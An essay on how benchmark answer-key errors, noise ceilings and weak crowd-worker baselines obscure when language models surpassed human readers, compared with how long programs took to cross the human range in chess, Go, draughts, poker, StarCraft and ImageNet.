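Comparing AI progress in reading with progress in chess requires knowing when a model first read as well as an average adult and when one first read better than the best person. Some language researchers doubt that the usual tests can show the second date. They think a language understanding benchmark works well while models are clearly worse than people, but becomes uninformative at about the point where models catch up. If so, benchmark records could show when a model outscored a particular group of paid workers but not when it overtook the best readers, so they wouldn't be evidence for either slow or fast progress.

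### How a faulty answer key hides good reading

Answer keys contain mistakes, and some questions have more than one defensible answer. These faults create a noise ceiling, a score above which the test cannot show which reader is better.

Suppose an excellent reader and a good one take a reading test with 100 questions. The answer key is wrong for five of them. Another three are ambiguous, and the key accepts only one of two reasonable answers.

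1. The excellent reader understands every passage and gets all 92 sound questions right.
2. On the five questions with a wrong key, the excellent reader's correct answers lose the points. On the three ambiguous questions, one answer happens to match the key. The total is 93.
3. The good reader gets 89 of the 92 sound questions right.
4. On two of the five questions with a wrong key, the good reader makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Two of the three ambiguous answers also match. The total is again 93.

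They tie, although the good reader has misread five passages and the excellent reader none.

The same sum works for any test. Let e be the share of questions with an unreliable key, a the reader's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the share of the unreliable ones on which the reader's answer happens to match the key. Then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

This gives 0.92 + 0.01 = 0.93 for the excellent reader and 0.89 + 0.04 = 0.93 for the good reader. Better reading raises *a* but can lower *m*, because a better reader is less likely to make the same mistakes as the person who wrote the answer key. Once *a* is close to 1 for every leading system, the ranking depends largely on *m*.

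A model can also score above the noise ceiling. If it has trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same people, it may have learned their habits, including the bad ones. To get 97 on the invented test, a reader would have to match at least five of the eight unreliable answers, and at least two of those would be plain mistakes, so a score that high would suggest that the model is familiar with the answer key more than that it reads well.

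If average adults score 88 on this test and models climb from 88 to 93 in two years, the scores show how long models took to go from average to good, but not how long they took, or will take, to go from good to excellent.

### How many answers are wrong

The best-known audit concerns MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the test's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, so someone who knew every answer and matched none of the faulty answer keys would score about 93.5%. Some questions had no correct option or more than one, and others omitted necessary information, such as one that referred to "equation 16" without including it.

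Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. Ten strong models scored between 55% and 60% on the full virology sample, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. Counting only the sound questions moved one version of Meta's Llama from 16th place to joint first. In law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues saw this as possible evidence that the models had seen the questions in training and memorised the wrong answers. Such memorisation would raise m in the formula without any gain in understanding.

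The share of bad questions is higher in reading tests than in MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave samples from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. On three reading comprehension tests, they found problems with up to 30% of the questions. Most of these questions were so open-ended that the answer key could not list every acceptable answer. Others, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", made no sense because workers had made small changes to real questions to produce "unanswerable" ones. The true share of bad questions may be higher, since the method misses any question on which all the models agreed with a faulty key.

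On most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But the other failures were real, and almost none of the models got everything right on the cleaned tests. For example, most models misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink. The models were from January 2025, and newer ones may do better.

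Vendrow and colleagues also describe what usually happens as benchmark scores rise. Models start below 50%, climb to 90 or 95%, and stop. Researchers then declare the benchmark saturated, attribute the remaining errors to noise and move to a harder test. Developers therefore stop recording scores in the range that matters for crossing times, because the difference between an average adult and an excellent reader on an ordinary reading test probably lies in those last few points.

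Errors also spread from one benchmark to the next, because test-makers save money by reusing old questions. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) looks for these errors with an item-response model, which treats each question as an opponent. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong label or a subjective answer, compared with 3% of the others. So researchers can find many bad questions without asking experts to reread a whole test.

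### What is left after researchers correct the key

Correcting faulty answer keys would restore the test if they were its only problem. A recent attempt to correct them involved a test of word meanings, in which the task is to read a sentence and choose the right sense of one word from a list in WordNet, a large dictionary database. For years the best published systems scored between about 79% and 83%, which looked like a limit of the systems.

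Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, started with a 4,917-question version of the test that other researchers had already corrected once. They used AI models to pick out 363 questions with suspicious answers, and three professional dictionary writers judged each one separately. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the answer. The review changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions, 27 because at least two judges found them unanswerable and 29 because all three disagreed. On the corrected test, the best model scored 95.6%, and the top three families of models were statistically tied.

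Philippov and colleagues then had leading models relabel the training examples of older systems, and retrained those systems without changing their design. The systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled, so bad labels had caused part of the plateau. Someone who had seen only the published scores could easily have taken the plateau as evidence that progress in language slows near human level.

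The correction is itself biased, because the lexicographers saw only the questions on which leading models' answers differed from the key. Every change therefore moved the key towards an answer that at least one of those models had given. Nobody knows how many errors remain among the 4,554 questions they did not review.

Experts still disagree even after a careful correction. On the hard questions, the three lexicographers' agreement was 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WordNet draws very fine distinctions. It separates "however" meaning "despite anything to the contrary" from "however" meaning "by contrast", and competent readers often can't say which one a writer meant. When Philippov and colleagues merged such neighbouring senses, the experts agreed more often, and a top model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. With the fine senses, the model did significantly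 worse than the experts.

So whether the model had caught up with the experts depended on how finely the test divided meanings. Neither version of the test could show that the model had overtaken them, because a better reading than theirs would lose points, as with the lawyer who missed a definition.

### Where the human score comes from

Even with a better answer key, researchers can still compare the model with the wrong people. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) gives an unusually full account of making a human baseline for GLUE, a suite of nine English tasks that includes judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and whether one follows from another.

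"Human vs. Muppet: A Conservative Estimate of Human Performance on the GLUE Benchmark" reports the human baseline of 93.6% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. All nine tasks used much the same method, with 20 practice examples and a majority vote of five workers. People scored 87.1 on average, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for BigBird.

A majority of five independent readers who are each right 80% of the time reaches about 94% because it can be right in three ways:

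- Exactly three are right, with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205.
- Exactly four are right, with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410.
- All five are right, with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328.

These add up to 0.942. The gain shrinks when some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose each reader has a 90% chance of getting each of 80 easy yes-or-no questions right, and a 40% chance on each of 20 hard ones. The average reader still gets 80%. The majority is right on 99% of the easy questions but only 32% of the hard ones, or about 86% overall.

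On the hard questions, then, the panel does worse than its average member, and an excellent reader who sees the right answer will usually be outvoted. Pooling therefore makes ordinary readers look very good at easy questions. It also hides how well the best readers do on hard ones, which someone looking for superhuman reading needs to know.

Nangia and Bowman call their figure a conservative estimate, and two of their comparisons support this. In one, their workers judged whether sentences were grammatically acceptable and scored 66.4 on a scale with a maximum of 100, while an earlier panel of five linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3. A model that scored 69 would have beaten the workers but not the students.

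When Nangia and Bowman counted only the questions on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose by 6.6 points to 93.7, while BERT's rose by only 3 points to 83.5. Many of the workers' errors on the full test had come from questions where the instructions were unclear or people could reasonably differ. Unclear instructions affected BERT less because it had learned from labelled examples. BERT's largest lead over the workers was in judging whether two questions posted on the website Quora were duplicates. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20. When BERT was given only 1,000 pairs, it scored below the workers. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write brief instructions that matched the labels, so BERT's advantage probably came from learning how Quora's labellers judged duplicates.

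For six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, the test-makers chose their workers more strictly. Only workers who did at least as well as the median in training could continue, and five of them then voted on each question (*SuperGLUE*, 2019), so the human baseline is the score of a committee of above-average crowd workers. That is probably well above an average adult's score, but nobody has shown how it compares with an expert reader's.

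### What claims of superhuman reading leave out

Many researchers nevertheless call a model superhuman once it passes such a baseline. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) still uses the word, in quotation marks, for scores above average human accuracy. By that standard, a chess program would be superhuman if it could beat a typical member of the public.

Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE, where the best systems had outscored people on six of the ten tasks. The systems answered every question, but on most tasks people answered only a random sample of 100. On a task of yes-or-no questions about short passages, that sample was 3% of the questions. People scored 89%, and with so few questions, chance could easily move their score by six points in either direction. The best system scored 92.4%, which is within that range.

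SQuAD, a test in which the reader marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question, had different faults. The instructions for its first version suggested that workers answer five questions in two minutes. To measure human performance, the researchers scored one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers, so a person could lose points just by marking slightly different words. Systems beat this human baseline by 8.3 points.

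Some answers in SuperGLUE's keys were also plainly wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key gives "yes" for whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. On a task about longer paragraphs, people got 18% of simple true-or-false judgements wrong. Declerck and colleagues suspect poor pay, though nobody had recorded what the workers earned.

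A high score may also come from patterns in the questions or from memorized answers rather than from reading. In several tests of whether one sentence follows from another, systems did surprisingly well without the first sentence. The workers who wrote the questions had often used a word like "not" to create a contradiction, and the systems had learned to associate such words with contradictions. On a test of factual questions, one system's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. These systems date from before ChatGPT, and modern models depend much less on such tricks. But modern models are trained on far more of the internet, so test-makers have more trouble finding questions that weren't in the training data.

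Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman language understanding. They also concede that nobody has run the experiments that would show people are still better. Their criticism applies to both sides of the dispute about speed, because a weak human baseline makes AI seem to reach superhuman level earlier than it does, while a low noise ceiling can make it seem stuck when it is still improving.

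### Matching people's scores and matching people

In a 2020 post later collected in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023), Lukas Finnveden tried to predict how language models' test scores would improve with model size. A natural language processing researcher objected in the comments that "human-level performance" on these tests is a much weaker requirement than "human equivalence".

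According to the objection, people paid to label text have no context or practical purpose to guide them, so on difficult examples they interpret the text or the instructions differently and disagree. Suppose the question is whether "Some guests left early" means that others stayed, and 60 people in 100 say that it does. All 100 have reasons for their answers. A model equivalent to a person would be sensitive to those reasons, and would change its answer if the sentence came from a logic exam instead of a friend's message. But a model can get a human-level score just by picking one of the two plausible answers, even if it understands nothing about why people disagreed.

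The commenter suggested stricter tests. In a contrast set, researchers make a small change to a passage, sometimes one that reverses the right answer, and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. In adversarial testing, people search for questions that humans agree on but the model gets wrong. Models of the time did much worse on many of these tests. The commenter also argued that if people reach only 90% on a task, a model that reaches 90% isn't reliable, because you wouldn't trust a person with the task either if the result mattered.

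Finnveden agreed that beating people on every question anyone could devise would be far harder, but doubted that this was the right standard. He argued that humans and AI systems have such different designs that each will be better at some things more or less by accident. By the time AI is better at everything, it will be vastly better at most things, and he cared more about when it first surpasses people at most things. He also suspected that after enough rounds of adversarial testing, the questions would rarely come up in ordinary life.

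His example was the success of human-computer teams in chess. He said that if we had required computers to beat humans in every situation, we would have concluded that they passed us at least 20 years later than they did. He added that the comparison with GPT-3 was imperfect, because GPT-3 had learned only by imitating people.

Finnveden's standard seems better for comparing reading with games, because people already apply it to chess. Anyone who insists that a superhuman reader must never make a mistake that a careful adult would avoid should apply the same rule to chess, where the climb would then have taken about sixty years instead of forty. But the commenter is right about what the scores measure. A score just above a committee of crowd workers doesn't establish that a model is better than the best people on most texts, which Finnveden's standard requires.

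### What a better test needs

Human baselines are still often poor or missing. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks, most of them for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. People given 24 seconds will score differently from people given an hour, on reading tests as well as image tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It covers the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. Declerck and colleagues had to piece together much of this information for SuperGLUE from separate papers.

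A test that could show when AI reading became superhuman would first need answers that experts accept. Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned benchmarks show that this is possible for simple questions, where a perfect score is now attainable. For hard questions, the experts should be able to revise their answers after seeing the evidence in the text. Otherwise the answer key can't be better than their first impressions. Where they still disagree, the test could either drop the question or record all the defensible readings and ask for every one.

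The test would also need expert readers, such as lawyers for contracts and editors for literary prose, who are paid well, have enough time and get the same questions and tools as the model. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers separately, so that anyone can find the best reader's score as well as the average. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private, so that models can't have seen them, and having an independent group check both the questions and the results. They also warn that a single run is not enough, because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts.

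Finally, the questions would have to be hard enough to leave room for a model to score above the best human. With easy questions, even a perfect answer key wouldn't help much, because both would make too few mistakes to compare. Suppose the best reader misses 1% of the questions and a model misses 0.5%. On a test of 1,000 questions, they would make about 10 and 5 mistakes, a difference that could easily be luck. It would take around 5,000 questions to be fairly sure the model was better, and if the key were wrong on 1% of those, the test would have about as many faulty questions as the reader made mistakes. If the questions were so hard that the reader missed 30% and the model 15%, the model would still make half as many mistakes, but 200 questions would be enough to show it.

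*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading questions by the share of the world's population that could answer them. If p is that share, the difficulty level is −log(p) in a chosen base. With base 10, one person in ten can answer a level-1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level-2 question. A score on this scale would have a clear meaning regardless of who took the test. The scale has no top, though hard reading questions are difficult to write.

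Romero and colleagues tried it on existing tests, including 32 reading questions from an international survey of 15-year-olds. One AI model first rated how demanding each question was, and others used the results of the people tested to estimate how the whole world would do. For most skills, success fell steeply as the rated demand rose. For comprehension it hardly fell, and Romero and colleagues conclude that the top levels need more difficult questions. The ratings may have missed what makes a text hard, so this doesn't show that people all read about equally well. The estimates for the world population are also uncertain. In a trial where the researchers knew the correct figures, the models were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 on school mathematics and science.

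Adversarial testing can keep supplying harder questions because people can always look for new ones that a model gets wrong. But a test made only of those questions will make the model look worse than people, however well it reads. For a fairer test, people would search just as hard for passages that expert readers misunderstand, such as contracts with an easily missed definition, and include equal numbers of questions that trip up the model and questions that trip up the experts.

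## How long the crossing took in games

The point at which programs became superhuman at a game is fairly easy to date, because the best human player can play against them directly. This avoids the main difficulty with reading tests, where the comparison depends on the answer key and on how researchers chose the crowd workers. The point at which programs reached the level of an average adult is less certain, because few people kept careful records of weak programs.

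*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the first beginner-level program to 1957 and the first superhuman one to 2006, a gap of 49 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years for Go, and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 for draughts, or checkers. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that programs took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and command them in real time. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for limit poker, in which the rules fix the size of each bet.

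| Game | Start point | End point | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Rated above the best human, 2006 | about 49 | AI Impacts |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Better than the top-ranked human, 2017 | over 30 | Grace |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | About level with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 | AI Impacts |
| Limit poker | Above-average player, 1997 | Practically unbeatable, 2015 | 18 | *AI Performance on Human Tasks* |
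| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20 | Korzekwa |

Chess histories often give about four decades instead of 49 years. The shorter figure comes from a chart that starts at a rating of 1300, whereas the table starts at 800. The table also ends later, in 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka at 2902, above Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts doesn't count Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 as the end, because a player can win a match against someone who is stronger overall. The exact year is uncertain because programs and people earned their ratings mostly in separate pools.

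The end date for Go comes from a small calculation. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but three games are too few to prove that it was better. In October a newer version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won even 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would have won more than half. The start date is less certain because it comes from informed guesses by people who knew the early programs.

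There is only thin evidence that a draughts program played at beginner level in 1956, the year Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television. A later program, Chinook, drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with cancer. That makes Chinook about as good as Tinsley, a little short of superhuman.

The StarCraft row is the least reliable, because its start date rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs and its end date comes from the sequel, StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 at StarCraft II in December 2018. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) recounts that many observers complained AlphaStar won because it could give commands faster and more accurately than any person. DeepMind then limited its speed to roughly a professional's. Gamepressure's *AI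 Among Top StarCraft 2 Players* reports that the limited version outperformed 99.8% of players, so some people were still better.

The poker row starts and ends with different versions of the game. Loki, the 1997 program, played against several opponents at once, while Cepheus, the 2015 program, plays the two-player version almost perfectly. A 2007 program called Polaris beat a team of six professionals, so ending the count at professional level would shorten the climb to about ten years. In no-limit poker, where players can bet as much as they have, professionals stayed ahead of programs until Libratus beat four of them in 2017.

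### Starting from an ordinary player

Four of the five rows start from a beginner, and the poker row starts from an above-average player. None starts from a measured average adult, though in chess an average adult is close to a beginner. Someone who plays regularly is a fairer match for an ordinary reader.

AI Impacts gives 1500 as the average chess player's rating. If programs improved at an even pace between 1957 and 2006, they reached 1500 in about 1973 and took another 33 years to pass the best human. In draughts, Samuel's program won a game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a good local player who became Connecticut champion four years later. Chinook's match with Tinsley came 32 years after that game. The 18-year figure for poker already starts from about the average player's level.

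The figure for chess is shorter if we count only home computers. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading program on the Swedish list was rated 1631 in 1984, and the leader had passed human level by 2005, 21 years later. But research laboratories had much stronger machines in 1984, so the field as a whole had started the crossing earlier.

Game programs therefore took about 20 to 35 years to go from the level of an ordinary practised player to the best in the world. Counting from that level instead of from beginner shortens the chess figure by only a third, because programs spent most of the time above the level of the average player. If reading worked the same way, most of the time from beginner to superhuman would come after a model could read as well as an average adult.

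### Search and faster hardware in chess

A traditional chess program chooses a move in three steps:

1. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth.
2. It gives each position at the end of these lines a score, by adding up features such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king.
3. It works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

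According to Silver and colleagues, Stockfish, a leading program of this type, improves on the method by using features designed by human experts and by skipping any line of play it can prove is worse than one it has already found.

The computing needed to look further ahead grows quickly. Suppose each side always has 10 moves to choose from. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million. Two more moves therefore take 100 times as much computing, so a steady rise in playing strength needs hardware whose speed keeps multiplying. Alan Turing worked through his own chess algorithm by hand in the early 1950s and needed 15 to 30 minutes per move to look two moves ahead. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second.

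Hardware's share of the climb is disputed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* finds that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in chess programs' strength since 1957. But programmers also got better at writing chess programs over those decades, so the 88% may include gains from better programming. When the paper analyzes changes between programs instead of overall levels, computing power explains only 3% of the variation. The paper notes that this is a harsh test, since programmers may need time to make use of a new machine.

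In experiments that run different programs on the same hardware, software accounts for a larger share of the progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish and attributed 30 to 50% of the last decade's progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Another experiment, cited in the computing power study, found that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. In principle, programmers could have beaten Kasparov several years before Deep Blue did, on a far cheaper machine, if they had known how to write the program. The four or five decades were therefore spent waiting for both better hardware and new ideas, and nobody has cleanly separated the two.

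### Neural networks and self-play in Go

The chess method worked badly in Go. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Scoring a position is also harder in Go. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and each one's value depends on the stones around it.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, describes two breaks with the old approach. The first, in 2006, was Monte Carlo tree search. Instead of examining every move, the program samples lines of play, finishes many games at random, and spends more time on the moves that have led to wins. Researchers used to the chess approach were shocked that a program could ignore most moves and play better. Programs soon reached strong amateur level and stayed near it for years.

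The second break was to let neural networks judge positions. Many programmers had thought such networks too slow and inaccurate for games, until DeepMind used one in 2013 to learn Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. AlphaGo combined this kind of learning with Monte Carlo tree search. One network suggested promising moves and another predicted the winner, so experts no longer had to write down what makes a position good. Both the search and the networks needed a lot of hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* estimates that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

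AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Experts had expected programs to need at least another decade to reach that level.

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) includes a chart that puts the version that beat Fan at about 3,100 Elo and the version that beat Ke at about 4,800, a gain of 1,700 points in 19 months. Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s, and at that pace the same improvement would have taken 20 years. The two sets of ratings use different scales, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that progress was uneven. The total of "over 30 years" includes decades of slow progress, a plateau at strong amateur level, and a rise through the whole professional range in less than two years, which observers in 2014 would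 have had little reason to expect.

### Decades for the field, hours for one program

AlphaGo started by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero learned only by self-play, which makes it possible to time each program's full progress from random moves to superhuman play.

| Program and game | Earlier champion program it passed | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 36 hours |
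| AlphaGo Zero, Go | The AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 2 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 30 hours |

The 36 hours come from *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that beat Lee. That version had needed several months of training, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. The AlphaZero times come from the final results in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The preprint a year earlier gave 8 hours for Go instead of 30. Kotaku Australia reported that AlphaStar, which began by studying human games, reached the top StarCraft II league in just over six weeks.

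Chess can therefore be used to argue that AI crosses the human range either slowly or quickly, depending on whether we measure the whole field's progress or one system's training time. The field took about 49 years and AlphaZero took less than four hours, a ratio of more than 100,000 to one.

The hours don't include the years of work on tree search and neural networks that made AlphaZero possible. Neither game went from having only mediocre programs to having a superhuman one overnight. Chess programs had been superhuman for 11 years when AlphaZero appeared, and AlphaGo had already beaten Ke Jie when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

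A more useful figure may be how long the field takes to reach superhuman play once it has a method capable of it. In Go, that took about four years, from the Atari program of 2013 to the match with Ke. In chess, the basic method was there from the start, but programs still needed decades of faster hardware and better programming to beat the champion. If the method that brought language models to average-adult reading can also take them past the best readers, progress may still be slow, as it was in chess. If it can't, models may plateau until someone finds a better method and then pass the best readers quickly, as happened in Go. That method may not be self-play, because reading has no equivalent of a won game.

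### Are board games exceptions?

Grace concluded in 2015 that narrow AI usually moves through the human range slowly. Besides chess and Go, she mentioned poker and backgammon, which took about two decades. Machine translation and driving also seemed to her to be improving gradually. She inferred that a general AI would need some time to get from the level of a minimally competent worker to that of an AI researcher. The few clear cases that took years instead of decades were easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic and simple board games.

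Grace cautioned that the games pose such similar problems that they "could easily all be exceptions". She also suggested that progress in chess and Go might have depended mostly on hardware, while progress in general AI might depend more on new algorithms or training data. AlphaGo's rapid progress, which began later that year and owed a great deal to a new algorithm, fits her warning better than her conclusion.

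Games may also be a biased sample. A commenter on Grace's post noted that people may choose competitive games because practice makes such a difference in them. A game in which everyone was nearly as good as the champion after a month wouldn't attract much competition. If so, popular games would have an unusually wide gap between ordinary and excellent players.

*Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show with clues in written English, is the game on AI Impacts' list that is closest to reading. IBM's Watson beat the champion Ken Jennings in 2011, and AI Impacts estimates that programs took only two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to above the best. It guesses that going all the way from beginner level would have taken at least a decade. But it assumed that beginners are as far below champions in *Jeopardy!* as in other games, so the guess isn't separate evidence that AI improves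 slowly at language.

The clearest counterexample is ImageNet, which is a large collection of labelled photographs rather than a game. In its best-known contest, a program gets five guesses at what each photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. The untrained level was an error rate of 19%, the median for five researchers and friends. A neural network called AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. The trained level was 5.1%, achieved by the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred images, and a program got down to 4.5% in 2015.

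Both human levels are based on very few people, and nobody knows what a gifted image labeller would score. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the same 5.1% error rate as the average human level, not the top one. It dates superhuman performance to 2017, when a program had halved the human error rate, so it counts two years from average to superhuman. It also notes that about 6% of ImageNet labels are wrong, which makes small differences between a person and a program hard to trust.

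A crude conversion to Elo points suggests that the crossing was short mainly because the range between the two human levels was narrow. If each photograph counts as an opponent, as with the reading questions earlier, the two levels were only about 250 points apart, compared with 2,000 for a chess beginner and a champion. The programs may not have been improving unusually fast. Their error fell from 15.3% to 4.5%, a gain of about 230 points, or nearly 80 a year, which is about twice the average pace of chess programs and close to that of Go programs.

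The range of human scores might be narrow because people are nearly equal at recognising things in photographs, having done it all their lives. Reading could be similar, in which case a crossing of a few years would not be surprising. Or the range might look narrow only because the better of two annotators set the top human score. Chess programs would have completed the crossing decades before Deep Blue if they had needed only to beat the better of two people who had practised for a week.

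## How long the crossing took on language tests

On several well-known reading tests, language models passed the human baseline within two years of the test's publication. People often quote these figures to show how fast AI learns language. They measure the time from the publication of a test on which models did badly to the day a model outscored one group of people. A crossing time instead requires the dates when models reached two human levels. Few language tests have two such levels, and those that do define them in very different ways.

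### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, a suite of nine English tasks, came out in the spring of 2018. An early system built on ELMo, one of the first pretrained language models, scored 66.5. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8 later that year, and BERT reached about 80. According to *SuperGLUE*, the leading score was 88.4 by early July 2019, above the human baseline of 87.1. GLUE had been out for about 15 months.

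Scores differed widely between the tasks that made up the average, and models had beaten people on only four of the nine. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, models had climbed from 56%, close to guessing, to 86.3%, but people were still nearly eight points ahead. GLUE also included a separate set of sentence pairs that experts had written to test particular difficulties, such as double negatives. On a scale where guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 1, people got 0.80 on these pairs and models got 0.42. By this measure, models would have reached the human level well after 2019.

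GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, had already opened in May 2019. Its creators asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 suggestions. They tried the suitable ones on people and on a system built from BERT, then dropped any that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for the system. They wanted most college-educated English speakers to be able to solve the eight remaining tasks. Their best system scored 71.5 against a human baseline of 89.8, a gap they expected to be hard to close. About a year later, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) described performance on SuperGLUE as essentially human-level. A model passed the baseline around the turn of 2021, about 20 months after SuperGLUE opened, with a score of 90.3 as reported by the AI Index.

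If test-makers drop every task that current models do well, they start measuring when models look worst compared with people. The time models take to reach the human baseline then depends partly on how hard the tasks they found that year were. So taking 20 months on SuperGLUE and 15 on GLUE doesn't show that progress was slowing down.

The human baseline also left little room for systems to score higher. People scored 100% on two of SuperGLUE's tasks, choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Even a perfect system could therefore beat the baseline only on the other six.

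Each suite has only one human baseline. These baselines come mostly from panels of crowd workers, who probably did better together than an average adult would alone. If the scores reflect reading comprehension rather than shortcuts, models had passed the average adult on short tasks of this kind by early 2021 at the latest. The scores don't show how much better the best readers would have done.

### Crowd workers and the ceiling on RACE

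*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) has two human levels. It contains nearly 98,000 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. One passage is set at a time when the person receiving a letter paid the postage. A young woman hands a letter back to the postman, saying she can't afford it, and a stranger pays for her. She then explains that she didn't need the letter, because her fiancé had drawn signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work. One question asks why she handed the letter back. The right answer is that she already knew what the letter would tell her, and one of the wrong options repeats her excuse about the money.

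The lower human level is 73.3%, which crowd workers scored on a sample of 500 questions. They scored 85.1% on the questions for younger pupils and 69.4% on those for older pupils, which have longer passages. A worker earned $0.70 or $1.00 for reading a passage and answering five questions about it. Lai and colleagues doubted that every worker had read carefully.

Their doubt seems reasonable, since these exams are for teenagers learning English as a foreign language. Crowd workers also fell well below more careful readers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowd workers who were native English speakers got about 69% right, whether or not they described themselves as experts in English. Local students got 80.8%, although English was their second language. An attentive average adult might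 therefore score well above 73.3% on RACE, and models would have reached that level later than they passed the crowd workers.

The upper level, 94.5%, is the share of questions that Lai and colleagues found to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer when they checked them by hand. They called it the ceiling for human performance, but no one obtained that score. It is a noise ceiling, set by the faulty questions, and an excellent reader should score close to it, with perhaps one extra point from lucky guesses on those questions.

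The distance between the two levels is larger than it looks. To see this, convert each score p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It measures the same thing as the Elo formula in different units, with one unit equal to about 174 Elo points.

- The best model of 2017 scored 44.1%, or 0.8 right answers for each wrong one. Its log-odds were −0.2.
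- The crowd workers scored 73.3%, or 2.7 right answers for each wrong one. Their log-odds were 1.0.
- The ceiling of 94.5% means 17 right answers for each wrong one. Its log-odds are 2.8.

The 2017 model scored 29 percentage points below the crowd workers, a gap of about 1.2 units of log-odds. The crowd workers scored 21 points below the ceiling, but that gap is larger in log-odds, at 1.8 units. A model that improved steadily in log-odds would take almost 50% longer to cross the second gap than the first.

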